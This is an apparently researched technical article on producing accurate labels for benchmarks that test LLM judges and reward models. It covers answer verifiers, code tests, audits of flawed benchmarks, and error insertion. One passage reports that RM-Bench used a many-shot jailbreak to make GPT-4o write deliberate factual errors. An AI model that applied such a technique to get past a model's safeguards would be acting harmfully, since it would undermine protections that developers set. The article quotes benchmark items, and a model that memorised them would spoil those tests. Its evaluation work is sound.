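| [20, 30) | No | Reject | **Accept** | Reject |

Errors are in bold. The third row is the least obvious. A verifier that solves the inequality will find that x lies between 2 and 3 or between −8 and −7. This is correct algebra for a different question, and the result doesn't match the key. Even the first row could be misread, because (20, 30) can also mean a point in the plane.

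A model that compares the answer with the key should accept the first three answers and reject the fourth, provided it detects the bracket. The notation wouldn't matter if the question were multiple choice.

RM-Bench, a test set for reward models, contains a bad pair for this question. Its labels for GPT-4o's responses to MATH questions came from comparing them with the key, and a response that gave the answer in set notation, as in the second row, was labelled incorrect. Land and Bikel report that the response labelled correct gave [20, 30), although they also quote it as (20, 30). Whichever interval it gave, the label is wrong because the response labelled incorrect is right.

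Aggarwal and colleagues give three more examples of correct answers that a SymPy comparison rejected. In one, the key was −4ni and the response was −4in, with the i in a different typeface. In another, the key began with the words "The generating function is" and used n as its index where the response used m. In the third, the key and the response gave the same probability density in different layouts. They partly attribute that failure to the order of the terms, but SymPy sorts the terms of a sum automatically, so the notation or text around the formula is the more likely cause.

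Some questions can't be settled by any verifier, because the answer depends on a convention the question doesn't state. One JudgeBench question asks for the geometric mean of 8 and −10. One response gives 4i√5, using complex numbers, and the other gives "undefined", which is the usual convention for real numbers. The answer key marks the first as correct. Better parsing can't fix this, so the question should be removed.

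Builders can avoid much of this trouble by choosing questions carefully. Luo and colleagues kept only the problems with numerical answers from one large maths collection so that they could check the answers reliably. Checking numbers still requires rules for rounding, units, and whether "20" matches "20%", but a builder can settle these by stating the required form in the question.

### When a symbolic verifier and a model disagree

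Aggarwal and colleagues tested whether a model checks complicated answers better than math-verify does. They had two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, answer questions whose keys were equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. Math-verify and o3 then compared the answers with the keys. The researchers sampled 100 answers that only math-verify accepted and 100 that only o3 accepted.

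Eight people labelled 50 cases each, with two people per case, and they could answer "I don't know". Aggarwal and colleagues kept the 168 cases on which both people gave the same verdict. The answer was equivalent to the key in 75 of these and not equivalent in the other 93. They named the result Principia VerifyBench, which is separate from VerifyBench, the test set for judges with reference answers.

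The model o3 was right in 94.05% of the cases, or 158 of 168. Since exactly one of the two verifiers is right whenever they disagree, math-verify was right in the other 10. The totals also show what kinds of mistakes it made. It must have accepted at least 83 wrong answers and rejected at least 67 correct ones. All three of the published examples are correct answers that the software rejected, which could give the impression that symbolic verifiers are merely too strict, but math-verify also let through many wrong answers. (The sample contained equal numbers of each kind of disagreement, so it can't show which mistake is more common in practice.)

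The 94% figure is o3's accuracy only on cases where the two verifiers disagreed, so it doesn't count any cases where both were wrong. It also leaves out 32 cases that people couldn't settle, which were probably among the hardest. Math-verify would presumably do much better on plain numbers. The result is still strong evidence that a capable model given the answer key verifies complicated expressions better than symbolic software does.

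For pairs, the safest policy is to drop disputed responses, as Tan and colleagues did. Accepting o3's verdict on all of them would leave roughly 6% of those labels wrong. But on questions with complicated answers, dropping them tends to leave correct responses that are written in the same form as the answer key. If it removes many correct responses, it may be better to accept the model's verdict and have a person check a sample.

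#### Smaller and inconsistent graders

Results for o3 don't carry over to every model. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 models of up to 14 billion parameters by giving them a question, the answer key and a response, and asking whether the response was correct. Each model made 64,824 judgements per setting. The reference labels came from rules that normalised numbers, compared formulas symbolically and matched option letters. The best model, Phi-4, agreed with these labels 89.55% of the time.

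Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct agreed 86.8% of the time when it gave a one-word verdict and 83.7% when it reasoned first. Luo and colleagues used the same model to grade five of their datasets. They showed it only the final answer, which should make the comparison easier, and repeated part of the grading with two other models. Both precautions are worth copying, the first because a grader that sees a long, persuasive solution may judge the solution instead of comparing the two answers.

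Something like this may explain an odd result from Laddha and colleagues. The best models agreed with the rules on 92% to 97% of the maths responses, but on only 76% to 80% of those for HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test about how everyday situations continue. HellaSwag should be easier to grade, because a grader with the key only has to match one option with another. Perhaps the models answered the questions again and graded against their own answers instead of the key. Or the rules may have misread some responses, so that the models' correct grades were counted as errors.

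A model grader's verdicts can also contradict each other. Aggarwal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B compare eight answers to the same question in pairs. In some cases it judged that the first answer matched the second, and the second matched the third, but the first didn't match the third. At least one of those three verdicts must be wrong. A builder can check for such contradictions by comparing accepted responses with each other as well as with the key, then rechecking any with conflicting verdicts. The builder can also remove questions that repeatedly produce conflicts. Aggarwal and colleagues removed 128 of their 2,286 test problems because the verdicts on them varied so much.

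### Constraint functions

Some instructions need no answer key because a short program can check whether a response follows them. IFEval, one of PPE's source datasets, consists of instructions of this kind, such as "write at least 300 words" or "use no commas". The verifier is a function that takes the response and the constraint's settings (for example, the 300-word minimum), counts or searches the text, and returns true or false.

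These labels don't depend on any model's judgement, and the task is surprisingly hard for models. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) ran GPT-5.4 on the 159 questions of this type in RewardBench 2. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 gave the correct response the highest score only 34.0% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice among the four responses. Ties counted as errors, which lowered this figure. Scoring each response eight times and averaging the scores raised accuracy to 48.8%. A judge that could write and run a few lines of code would presumably do far better, but some of the remaining errors are due to incorrect labels.

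A constraint function checks an instruction literally, which may differ from how a reader would check it. One prompt in RewardBench 2 asks for at least ten single-word palindromes of five or more letters. Land and Bikel counted seven valid ones in the response labelled correct and eight in one labelled incorrect. The first response also lists "rottor", a misspelling of "rotor" that still reads the same backwards. A function that only reverses the letters would count it, but one that also consults a dictionary wouldn't. Neither response reaches ten by Land and Bikel's count, and they suggest that the function may have counted invalid words.

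False fails often come from decisions about what counts as a sentence, paragraph or word. Software that splits text at full stops may break "Dr. Smith" across two sentences. One prompt requires the word "aside" in the 15th sentence. The response labelled correct has it in the fifth item of a list of notes, and a response labelled incorrect has it where item 15 of a numbered list would be. Land and Bikel think the labelling is wrong. They may be right, but item 15 of a list isn't necessarily the 15th sentence, and two careful people could count differently. Constraints that depend on counting sentences, paragraphs or hyphenated words are therefore worth avoiding.

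A constraint function also can't detect other faults in the response. The palindrome prompt included a question about travelling near the speed of light, and the response labelled correct got the physics wrong. For a clean pair, the two responses should be about equally good apart from the constraint.

### Short factual answers

For a question with a short factual answer, the simplest verifier converts the response and the key to lower case, removes punctuation and words such as "the", and checks whether they are identical. When this rejects a correct answer, the answer is usually a name. If the key is "Murray Rothbard", an exact match rejects "Murray Newton Rothbard", although both names refer to the same person.

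One remedy is to list the accepted variants of each answer. TriviaQA, a large set of quiz questions, provides alternative names for many of its answers. Longer lists reduce false fails but raise the risk of false passes, because a short variant may fit more than one person, as "George Bush" fits two American presidents. Searching for a variant anywhere in the response is even riskier, because it accepts "It wasn't George Bush".

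A model given the answer key can handle names better, and many researchers now use one. Luo and colleagues used one for TriviaQA and for SimpleQA, a set of short questions from OpenAI, each designed to have a single, indisputable answer. Their grader takes the question, the key and the response's final answer, and outputs "YES" or "NO".

#### Refusals and hedged answers

A grader whose only labels are "correct" and "incorrect" has to mark "I don't know" as incorrect. That may be acceptable for measuring how many questions a model gets right, but it makes a poor pair, because a judge can see that one response contains no answer and pick the other without knowing any facts. SimpleQA's grading has a third category for questions the model didn't attempt, which builders of pairs can use to remove refusals before pairing. They can also remove responses that name two candidate answers without choosing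 between them.

The opposite mistake is to accept a refusal because it contains nothing false. Land and Bikel give an example from the factual part of RewardBench 2, where a user asks for a description of a "frozen Venusian planet". The response labelled correct only explains that Venus is extremely hot. Another response also notes the heat, but then describes what a frozen Venus might be like, which is evidently what the user wanted. Nearly all the strong models preferred this second response. Under the ordering that Tan and colleagues propose, which puts following instructions before factual accuracy, it should have been the one labelled correct.

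#### Answers that change

Saturn had 82 known moons in 2020 and 274 by March 2025. An answer key from 2020 would mark a current model's correct answer wrong and the outdated answer right. The labels in the resulting pair would be reversed, so a judge with outdated knowledge would score better on it than a judge with current knowledge.

The best protection against answers that change over time is to choose questions about fixed events. Otherwise, the question itself should include a date, such as "How many moons of Saturn were known at the end of 2020?" Neither the generator nor the judge will see a date recorded in a separate file. Searching for phrases such as "currently", "the latest" and "the most" will find many questions whose answers can change, but many others contain no such phrase.

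### Long answers and labels without a key

A short answer key covers only one claim. If a model answers correctly and then adds three paragraphs of background, the verifier checks only the answer, so the label doesn't guarantee that the background is true. This matters most when the response labelled correct contains an invented detail and the other response is wrong only in its main answer.

Long responses usually contain errors. If each claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the claims are independent, a response with 20 claims has only a 67% chance of being entirely true. Asking the generator for a single sentence mostly avoids this problem. The alternative is to break the response into claims and check each against a source, which is slow and expensive.

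Without either precaution, one false claim in a long answer is easy to miss. Land and Bikel describe a pair in the original RewardBench about business etiquette in Japan. One response lists 13 mostly generic norms and says that women are expected to take the lead in business meetings, which is the reverse of the usual practice. The other is short and accurate. The long list was labelled correct because GPT-4 had scored it higher.

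RewardBench 2 is stricter. Its factual questions have no answer key, so it keeps a label only if two language models agree on it. According to Land and Bikel, the correct responses are ordinary GPT-4o answers to real users' prompts, and the incorrect ones are answers GPT-4o wrote when told to include subtle errors.

Requiring two labelling models to agree removes many random mistakes but far fewer of the mistakes they share. Suppose each model is wrong about 10% of responses. If their errors are independent, only about 1.2% of the labels they agree on will be wrong. If half of each model's errors instead come from false beliefs that both models hold, perhaps learned from the same web pages, about 5.8% of the agreed labels will be wrong.

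A judge under test may well make the same factual errors as models that label from memory, since it probably learned from much of the same text. It then gains a point for each error it shares with them. The main difference when a model compares responses with an answer key is that the key determines what counts as true, though the model can still misread a response.

One example in RewardBench 2 shows how such a label can go wrong. The user asks for a detailed comparison of the specifications of two handheld organisers, one from 1985 and one from 1988. The response labelled correct gives the wrong processor and display for the older device. A response labelled incorrect gets these details right but doesn't really make the requested comparison. Land and Bikel consider the pair a matter of opinion, which is reasonable. But if the pair is used to test factual accuracy, a judge gets credit for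 choosing the response with the invented hardware details.

The agreement rule also removes claims that the labelling models disagreed on, although these are the claims most likely to separate a good judge from a mediocre one. A builder who must use model labels should choose labelling models that can look up sources and that come from different developers than the judges under test. The builder should also publish the models' names so that users can see which judges are related to them.

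## Checking code with tests

A verifier can check a program by running it on each test input and comparing the output with the expected one. The verifier labels the program "correct" if it passes every test and "incorrect" otherwise. The judge usually sees only the problem and the code, so it has to decide whether the program is correct by reading it.

### How a verifier runs a program

Code written by a model may delete files, loop forever or fill the memory, so the verifier runs it in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the network and from anything the code could damage. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides an open-source sandbox that handles more than 20 programming languages. The verifier also limits time and memory, and a program fails a test if it gives a wrong output, crashes or exceeds either limit.

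Sometimes a program fails because of the sandbox. In one JudgeBench pair, the response labelled incorrect crashed because it imports a Python package, sortedcontainers, that the sandbox didn't have. Land and Bikel consider its algorithm the more efficient of the two, and expect the response labelled correct to be too slow for LeetCode, the site the problem came from. Their prediction about speed is less certain, but either way the label depends on which packages the sandbox had. In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) avoided some of these problems by copying the compiler set-up of Codeforces, the contest site whose verdicts they wanted to reproduce.

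The generator shouldn't see the tests, because it could write a program that simply returns the expected outputs. Contest problems therefore show a few examples and keep the other tests hidden. LeetCode and Codeforces don't publish their hidden tests, as *VeriContest* (2026) notes, so datasets built from their problems need tests from elsewhere. A program that passes those tests might still fail on the original site.

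The same program can also pass on one run and fail on the next, perhaps because it uses random numbers or finishes close to the time limit. Running each response three times and dropping any whose verdict changes removes most of these cases. If a correct program times out by chance in 2% of runs, and the runs are independent, it will fail all three 8 times in a million. Runs on an overloaded machine aren't independent, so it helps to spread them out. Repeated runs won't catch a missing package, because it causes the same failure every time.

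### What a pass shows

Code that passes its tests may still have faults that the tests didn't catch. The Python function below should report whether a whole number from 1 to 1,000,000 is prime.

```python
def is_prime(n):
    for d in range(2, int(n ** 0.5) + 1):
        if n % d == 0:
            return False
    return True
```

The function is wrong only for the input 1, which isn't prime. The loop has no divisors to test, so the function returns True.

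Suppose a fault affects a share f of the possible inputs, and each of n tests uses an input drawn at random. The probability that every test misses the fault is (1 − f)^n.

| Share of inputs affected | 25 tests | 250 tests | 2,500 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.78 | 0.08 | almost 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.99998 | 0.9998 | 0.998 |

The function above belongs in the last row. A 95% chance of catching its fault would require about 3 million random tests, which is more than testing every input once would. A person who thought to test the number 1 would catch it immediately.

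Measuring how much of the code the tests run doesn't solve this. The inputs 7 and 9 together run every line of the function without revealing the error. *VeriContest* averages 246 tests per problem, which run 99.6% of the lines in its reference solutions. This is a good sign, but a faulty program may contain special cases that the reference solution doesn't have.

Tests can also miss programs that are too slow. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) describes a contest problem with a row of up to 100,000 squares of different heights, where the task is to find the longest walk to the right that never goes up. One inefficient program passed both small tests and large random ones, because downhill stretches are short when the heights are random. When the heights fell steadily from left to right, its running time grew quadratically with the length of the row, and it timed out.

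### A false pass on every input

*RM-Bench* (2024) took its coding questions from HumanEvalPack and used unit tests to label the responses. One question asks for a JavaScript function that counts the even and odd palindromes from 1 to n and returns both counts. (A palindrome is a number that reads the same backwards.) The response labelled correct ends with this line:

```javascript
return (evenCount, oddCount);
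```

This would return both numbers in Python, but in JavaScript a comma used this way discards the first value and keeps the second, so the function returns only the odd count. For n = 3, the palindromes are 1, 2 and 3, and the answer should be [1, 2], but the function returns 2. The response labelled incorrect returns both counts correctly, so a judge that interprets the JavaScript correctly loses a point on this pair.

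Land and Bikel attribute false passes in this part of RM-Bench to tests that don't cover the failing case. That explanation doesn't fit this example. The function returns a single number for every input, so any test that compared the result with a pair of numbers should have failed. An error in running the tests or reading their results seems more likely. For example, many JavaScript tests use `console.assert`, which in Node.js prints a message when a check fails but lets the program finish normally. A verifier that checked only whether the program finished normally would record a pass.

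Adding more tests wouldn't fix a fault like that. A better precaution is to give the verifier an obviously wrong program in each language, such as a function that returns nothing, and check that the verifier rejects it.

### Finding the faults that tests miss

In 2023, the EvalPlus project showed that many faulty programs passed the tests in HumanEval and MBPP, two popular sets of short programming tasks. It generated many more tests by altering and recombining the inputs of existing ones. (The project also produced MBPP-Plus, a source dataset for PPE.) The method is fully automatic and works well when almost any input of the right type is valid. It works less well on contest problems, which often have complicated rules about which inputs are valid.

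More recent projects usually have a language model write a program that generates inputs. The program can produce very large tests, such as a graph with a million points, which a model couldn't write out directly. Generated tests can catch considerably more errors. *OJBench* (2025) found that every model it tested scored lower as the number of tests increased. In *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026), a program passed a benchmark's whole test suite but failed on a newly generated input.

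Shi and colleagues went further by aiming tests at particular programs. Their system reads a program, looks for a weakness and writes an input to exploit it. An input counts only if it obeys the problem's rules, a trusted solution handles it correctly and the target program fails. The best model they tried, DeepSeek V3.2, found such inputs for 65% of the wrong programs that earlier tests had accepted. On 2,000 contest problems, the share of wrong programs rejected rose from about 85% to 96%, while the share of correct programs accepted stayed at about 96%.

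How often a verifier rejects wrong programs makes a large difference to label accuracy. If the generator is right half the time and the verifier accepts 96% of correct programs, then rejecting 85% of wrong programs leaves 14% of the responses labeled "correct" wrong. Rejecting 96% of wrong programs reduces this to 4%. On harder problems, where the generator is right a fifth of the time, these error rates rise to 38% and 14%.

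The 96% figure may be too optimistic for new programs, because Shi and colleagues seem to have measured it on the same programs they wrote the tests to break. This matters less for someone building response pairs, who already has the programs that need labels and can write tests to break each one.

### Tests that reject correct programs

CodeContests, a large collection of contest problems, includes additional tests generated automatically by altering existing ones. Wang and colleagues had a model write programs to check whether these tests obeyed the rules of each problem, and only 67.1% of the 1.18 million tests did. A correct program may crash or never finish on a test that breaks the rules, for example if the problem promises that a graph has no loops and the test includes one.

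They then ran 1.72 million human submissions, already marked correct or incorrect, against the tests for about 10,000 of the problems. For more than 4,000 of these problems, the tests rejected at least 90% of the correct programs. The two main reasons were that some tests were invalid and that many problems have several right answers, while the tests accepted only one.

Suppose a program has to put ten tasks in an order that respects their prerequisites. If none has a prerequisite, there are 3,628,800 correct orders. A verifier can't reasonably store them all, so it needs a checker, a short program that checks whether the output has the required property. Wang and colleagues generated checkers for such problems and replaced all the tests. Their smallest version had about a quarter as many tests as the original, but over 80% more problems had tests that met their standard for telling correct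 programs from incorrect ones.

Checkers can be wrong too. Shi and colleagues tested theirs with wrong outputs that looked plausible and with correct outputs that differed from the reference solution's. Fixing the faults they found raised the share of correct programs accepted from 95.5% to 96.6%, and the share of wrong programs rejected from 82.1% to 84.0%.

Some labels are disputed because the question is ambiguous. One task in the original RewardBench asks for a Rust function that averages the whole numbers from n to m and rounds the result to the nearest integer. The response labelled correct rounds down, and the other rounds halves up. Land and Bikel call this label wrong because the first response "fails" whenever n + m is odd. But in those cases the average is exactly halfway between two integers, so both are equally near. Otherwise the average is a whole number and needs no rounding.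 Rounding halves up is the more familiar convention, but the question should have stated it.

#### The SWE-bench Verified audit

Unstated requirements are a bigger problem in tests taken from real software projects. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks in which a model has to fix a reported problem in an existing program. The tests come from the project's own fix, and the developers wrote them to check that change, without other solutions in mind.

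OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task.

| Problem found | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require a particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check behaviour that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
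| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

In one task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The task description never mentions that name, so a working fix that uses a different one fails before any test runs. Another task comes from a SymPy change that fixed three issues. The description covers only one, but the tests check all three.

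OpenAI deliberately chose tasks that o3 had trouble with, so the 59.4% isn't an estimate for the whole set. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the overall rate would be 16.4%. The rate among questions used to build pairs is probably closer to 59.4%, because mixed-outcome questions from SWE-bench Verified, which the generator solves only some of the time, would often be similarly hard tasks.

The problem gets worse when a generator recalls details that the task description leaves unclear. One Django task requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 solved it, and its written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from Django's release notes. If a generator recalled a name like this in one attempt but not in another, the verifier would label the first response correct and the second incorrect. A judge would have no fair way to choose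 between them if both fixed the reported problem equally well.

Human review had already failed to catch these faults. Before SWE-bench Verified came out in 2024, three experts had examined each of 1,699 candidate tasks to select its 500. OpenAI then recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests were too strict and others too lenient. In 9.4% of the tasks, the fault engineers named most often was tests that check too little. The figure from an automated review was 4.1%.

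### CodeJudgeBench

Jiang and colleagues built CodeJudgeBench from LiveCodeBench's contest problems and got most of its labels by running code. The judge can't run code in any of the benchmark's three tasks.

| Task | What the judge compares | How the label is obtained | Pairs | Best judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Two programs for the same problem | Running LiveCodeBench's tests | 2,103 | 82.0% |
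| Repairing code | Two repairs of the same faulty program | Running LiveCodeBench's tests | 2,409 | 84.9% |
| Testing code | Two tests, each with an input and an expected output | Comparing the expected output with the dataset's | 840 | 79.5% |

For each pair in the first two tasks, Jiang and colleagues randomly picked one program that passed every test and one that didn't. In the testing task, a model receives a problem and an input and must predict the output. The two tests in a pair use different inputs, so the judge can't just work out one output and see which test matches it.

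Jiang and colleagues tried 26 judges, showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on all three tasks. Models that reason at length before answering did much better than the rest. The rest averaged 53% to 59%, and guessing would give 50%. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, averaged 65.6%, while a 70-billion-parameter model trained specifically as a judge averaged 56.4%.

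How the judge sees the programs also affects its verdicts. Swapping their order changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14 percentage points. When judges scored each program on its own, on a scale of 1 to 5, they gave both programs the same score in 37% to 60% of pairs. Average accuracy was 70.3% when judges saw only the code, 71.4% when they saw the full response, and 69.3% when they saw the code without its comments.

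The results by difficulty are harder to interpret. Jiang and colleagues sorted the pairs into easy, medium and hard by how many of the strongest judges got them right, which partly accounts for the low scores on the hard pairs. Many judges scored below 50% on these, but this doesn't mean they prefer faulty code. Pairs with wrong labels would also tend to be rated hard, because good judges would appear to fail on them. Jiang and colleagues relied on LiveCodeBench's existing tests and don't report strengthening them. Wang and colleagues list LiveCodeBench among the datasets without custom checkers, so its tests could also reject correct code when a problem has several valid outputs.

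More recent judges are considerably better. In *JURIST*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave judges four programs for each of 131 recent LiveCodeBench problems. At least one program passed the tests on 87.0% of the problems, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose a passing program on 86.3%. All four programs passed on most of the problems, so only about 31 tested the judge's ability to choose. The figures imply that Claude was right on about 30 of these. A much smaller judge, which Qin and colleagues trained on labels from unit tests, was right on 90.2% of them. The sample is small, but with judges this accurate, a few wrong labels could account for most of their apparent mistakes.

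### A procedure for labelling programs

1. **Run known solutions.** Collect programs that the contest site accepted, using as many different approaches as possible, along with some that it rejected. Deliberately broken copies of a good solution are useful too. If the tests reject an accepted program, find out why before using the problem. Wang and colleagues made a stricter version of their dataset by keeping only problems whose tests judged at least 90% of correct programs and 90% of incorrect ones accurately.

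2. **Strengthen the tests.** *AutoCode* (2025) combines four useful kinds: every possible small input, large random inputs, inputs designed to defeat common shortcuts, and inputs that make slow programs as slow as possible. Check that each new input obeys the problem's rules, and get the expected output from a trusted solution. Then run the known solutions again, since the new tests may be faulty.

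3. **Run every response at least three times.** Use the same sandbox throughout, and record the reason for each failure.

4. **Try to break the responses labelled correct.** Ask a strong model to find a valid input on which each one fails. This is affordable because there is only one such response per pair.

5. **Discard pairs where the incorrect response fails only because of a timeout or its output format.** Running it again with ten times the time limit helps to distinguish a slow program from a wrong one. Keep these pairs only if speed or format is what the judge is supposed to assess, and state the limit or format in the question. Always discard failures caused by a missing package, unless the question said which packages were available.

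6. **Save an input on which each incorrect response fails.** Anyone who doubts the label can then check it with a single run. No single run can confirm that a response is correct, so publish the tests it passed as well.

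## Writing errors into correct responses

A generator that rarely fails produces few natural errors, and the builder can't choose what kind they are. The builder can instead write a mistake into a correct response. Almost any correct response can then be paired with an altered copy, even if the generator always gets the question right.

The builder starts from a response that the verifier accepted, changes one thing, reworks everything that depends on it, and runs the verifier again to confirm that the result is wrong. Suppose the question asks for the last digit of 7^2026. The last digits of the powers of 7 repeat in the cycle 7, 9, 3, 1. Since 2026 = 4 × 506 + 2, the answer is the second digit in the cycle, 9. Here are three ways to alter this solution.

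| Version | Working | Final answer | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2026 = 4 × 506 + 2, so take the second digit | 9 | Accepts |
| Remainder changed | 2026 = 4 × 506 + 3, so take the third digit | 3 | Rejects |
| Quotient changed | 2026 = 4 × 516 + 2, so take the second digit | 9 | Accepts |
| Only the final answer changed | 2026 = 4 × 506 + 2, so take the second digit | 3 | Rejects |

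Changing the remainder is a good way to insert an error, because it makes one step false and the rest follows from that step. Changing the quotient also makes a step false (4 × 516 + 2 is 2066), but the answer depends only on the remainder, so it is still 9 and the answer key can't be used to label the response incorrect. Changing only the final answer gives a valid label but a poor test, because a judge can see, without checking any arithmetic, that the answer contradicts the working.

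### Three designs

HumanEvalPack, which supplied RewardBench's coding pairs, has the simplest design. One of its creators added a bug by hand to each of 164 correct programs, as *OctoPack* (2023) describes. The most common bug is a wrong value (44 programs), such as a running product that starts at 0. The others are missing code (33), extra code (31), and a wrong operator (25), variable (23) or function (8). Each problem has the same type of bug in all six programming languages, which makes scores easier to compare across languages.

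RM-Bench uses inserted errors only for its chat questions. GPT-4o answered 519 factual prompts and then rewrote its answers with factual errors. The researchers got it to add the errors with a many-shot jailbreak, a long prompt full of examples of the unwanted behaviour. People checked both versions and dropped the prompt if either failed, which left 183 prompts according to the paper's text and 129 according to its statistics.

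GPT-4o then produced three versions of each response: detailed with formatting, detailed in plain text, and concise. Pairing each correct version with each incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. In three of them, both responses have the same style. The correct response has the more elaborate style in another three (the "easy" comparisons), and the incorrect response does in the remaining three (the "hard" ones).

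In one example from *RM-Bench*, the correct response says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the incorrect one says it illustrates entanglement. A reward model scored them 4.48 and 4.47, and gave 4.66 to a longer version of the incorrect response.

RankJudge tests judges on whole conversations about a reference document. One conversation in each pair has a flaw in a single turn. The flaw is one of seven types, such as contradicting an earlier answer or forgetting an earlier instruction. GPT-5.5 plans and writes the two conversations separately from the same document instead of editing a finished one, because a judge shown two otherwise identical texts could find the flaw by looking for the difference. Both conversations put the assistant in the same situation. If the flaw is an invented answer, for example, the user asks an unanswerable question in both, and only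 the better assistant admits that it doesn't know.

Three automated checks then confirm that each plan makes sense, that the flaw appears only in the planned turn, and that the document supports every other factual claim. Of 1,200 candidate pairs, 821 passed all three.

### What the builder gains

Judges can be scored more strictly when the location of an error is known. *RankJudge* gives credit only if the judge names the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw. For five-turn conversations, a random guess at all three would be right one time in 70, compared with one time in two when the judge only has to pick the better response.

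Judges often pick the right response for the wrong reason. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 2,000 pairs of answers or summaries based on a supplied text. For six of the judges, GPT-4o checked whether the explanation behind each correct verdict used the right criterion. Accuracy was about 20 percentage points lower when a verdict counted as correct only if its explanation also used that criterion.

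Knowing the type of each inserted error lets researchers see which types a judge tends to miss. In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026), judges found most of the false findings inserted into reports, but undercounted omissions whenever a report had more than one. With natural errors, an expert would first have to find and classify each one.

The builder can also control how hard the errors are to catch. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) inserted contradictions into 257 AI papers to test automated peer reviewers. At first they altered random sentences, which mixed contradictions of central claims with trivial changes to implementation details. They then had a model map how each paper's claims and evidence support one another, and chose targets at different distances from a main claim. This produced 1,164 altered papers. The reviewers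 generally caught fewer contradictions as the distance grew.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) made bugs harder to catch by having contractors test each one on a critic, a model that points out faults in code. The contractors were supposed to keep a bug only if the critic missed it at least once in three attempts. This rule wasn't strictly enforced, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler. Anyone who uses this method should leave that critic out of the final ranking, because the set over-represents the bugs it tends to miss.

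### How insertion fails

Sometimes the inserted change doesn't make the response wrong. One RM-Bench prompt asks for a recipe for opor ayam, an Indonesian chicken dish cooked in coconut milk, and the inserted error changes "curry" to "soup". "Soup" is a loose description, but hardly a factual error. Land and Bikel also found that the recipe labelled incorrect is complete and has more authentic spices, while the one labelled correct breaks off partway through.

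Code has the same problem. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) describes making bugs automatically by replacing operators with their opposites, such as + with −. In early trials, five of the altered programs still passed their tests. Either the change was harmless or the tests were too weak to detect it, so the tests gave no evidence for labeling these programs "incorrect".

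Later editing can also erase an error. RM-Bench's two concise versions of a response about the sorting algorithm Timsort differ only in whether they describe its merging of lists as a "merge sort-like approach" or a "divide-and-conquer approach". Merge sort is a divide-and-conquer method, so neither response is better.

Shortening did more damage to the correct responses. The concise chat versions average 40 tokens, less than a tenth the length of the originals. When a user asks how to make escargot, the response labelled correct is a one-sentence summary, and the one labelled incorrect is a full recipe with measurements and an oven temperature. Another user asks for a program and gets a sentence restating the task. Most people would prefer the longer response in these cases, even with a minor error. Land and Bikel's method flagged 32% of the hard chat comparisons as probably mislabelled,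 compared with 15% of the easy ones.

This makes the hard scores difficult to interpret. One Skywork reward model scored 70.1% on RM-Bench overall but only 46.6% on the hard comparisons, and RM-Bench attributes such drops to style bias. Style bias probably explains most of the drop, but in the chat section some of it must come from judges reasonably rejecting a response that didn't answer the question.

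In other cases the starting response was already wrong. One user asked for code in the Shakespeare Programming Language, in which programs look like plays. The response labelled correct is written in Brainfuck, an unrelated language, while the one labelled incorrect at least uses the right language.

Editing can leave traces too. In RM-Bench's chat section, detailed responses with inserted errors average about 16% longer than the correct ones. In the maths and code sections, where the errors are natural, the difference is under 1%. Teo and colleagues asked people to rate 50 of their contradictions. The raters judged that 34% didn't flow from the neighbouring sentences, but that only 8% sounded obviously AI-generated.

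RankJudge avoids some of these problems, but it still reports 17 faulty or ambiguous pairs in a manual check of 120. The model that wrote the conversations also had an advantage in judging them. GPT-5.5 ranked second among 21 judges on its own pairs and seventh when Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them, while Opus rose from eleventh to third. With natural errors, by contrast, generators tend to do worse on their own pairs. A planned flaw reflects the model's own version of that flaw, which may make it easier for the same model to recognise. In the radiology experiment, however, GPT-4.1 had no noticeable advantage in finding the errors it had inserted.

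### Whether inserted errors resemble real ones

Frick and colleagues argue that inserting errors into a good response biases how errors look and how they arise, so the resulting pairs don't represent what a reward model encounters during training. PPE therefore uses only what they call "unforced" errors.

Reviewing errors one at a time can miss a problem with the whole set, because each error can look realistic while the set is unrepresentative. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators mistook 164 of 196 model-written faulty programs for students' work, and on average rated them more plausible than real students' programs. But 68% of the model's bugs were faulty conditions or boundary errors, while the students' mistakes were much more varied.

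Whether an error is realistic also depends on whose work the judge will grade. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) reports that language models' maths errors cluster more tightly than people's. This is a serious problem when testing a judge that marks homework, but much less of one when testing a judge that only reads model responses.

Inserted errors can closely match natural ones on a narrow task. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) collected 100 faulty multiplications from a model and cut each one off just before the first wrong step. It then drew 10,000 errors for that step from a program designed to imitate the model's mistakes. Nearly all the real errors appeared at least once, and many appeared often. But there are relatively few ways to get a multiplication wrong, and a similar program for proofs or long factual answers would be much harder to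 write.

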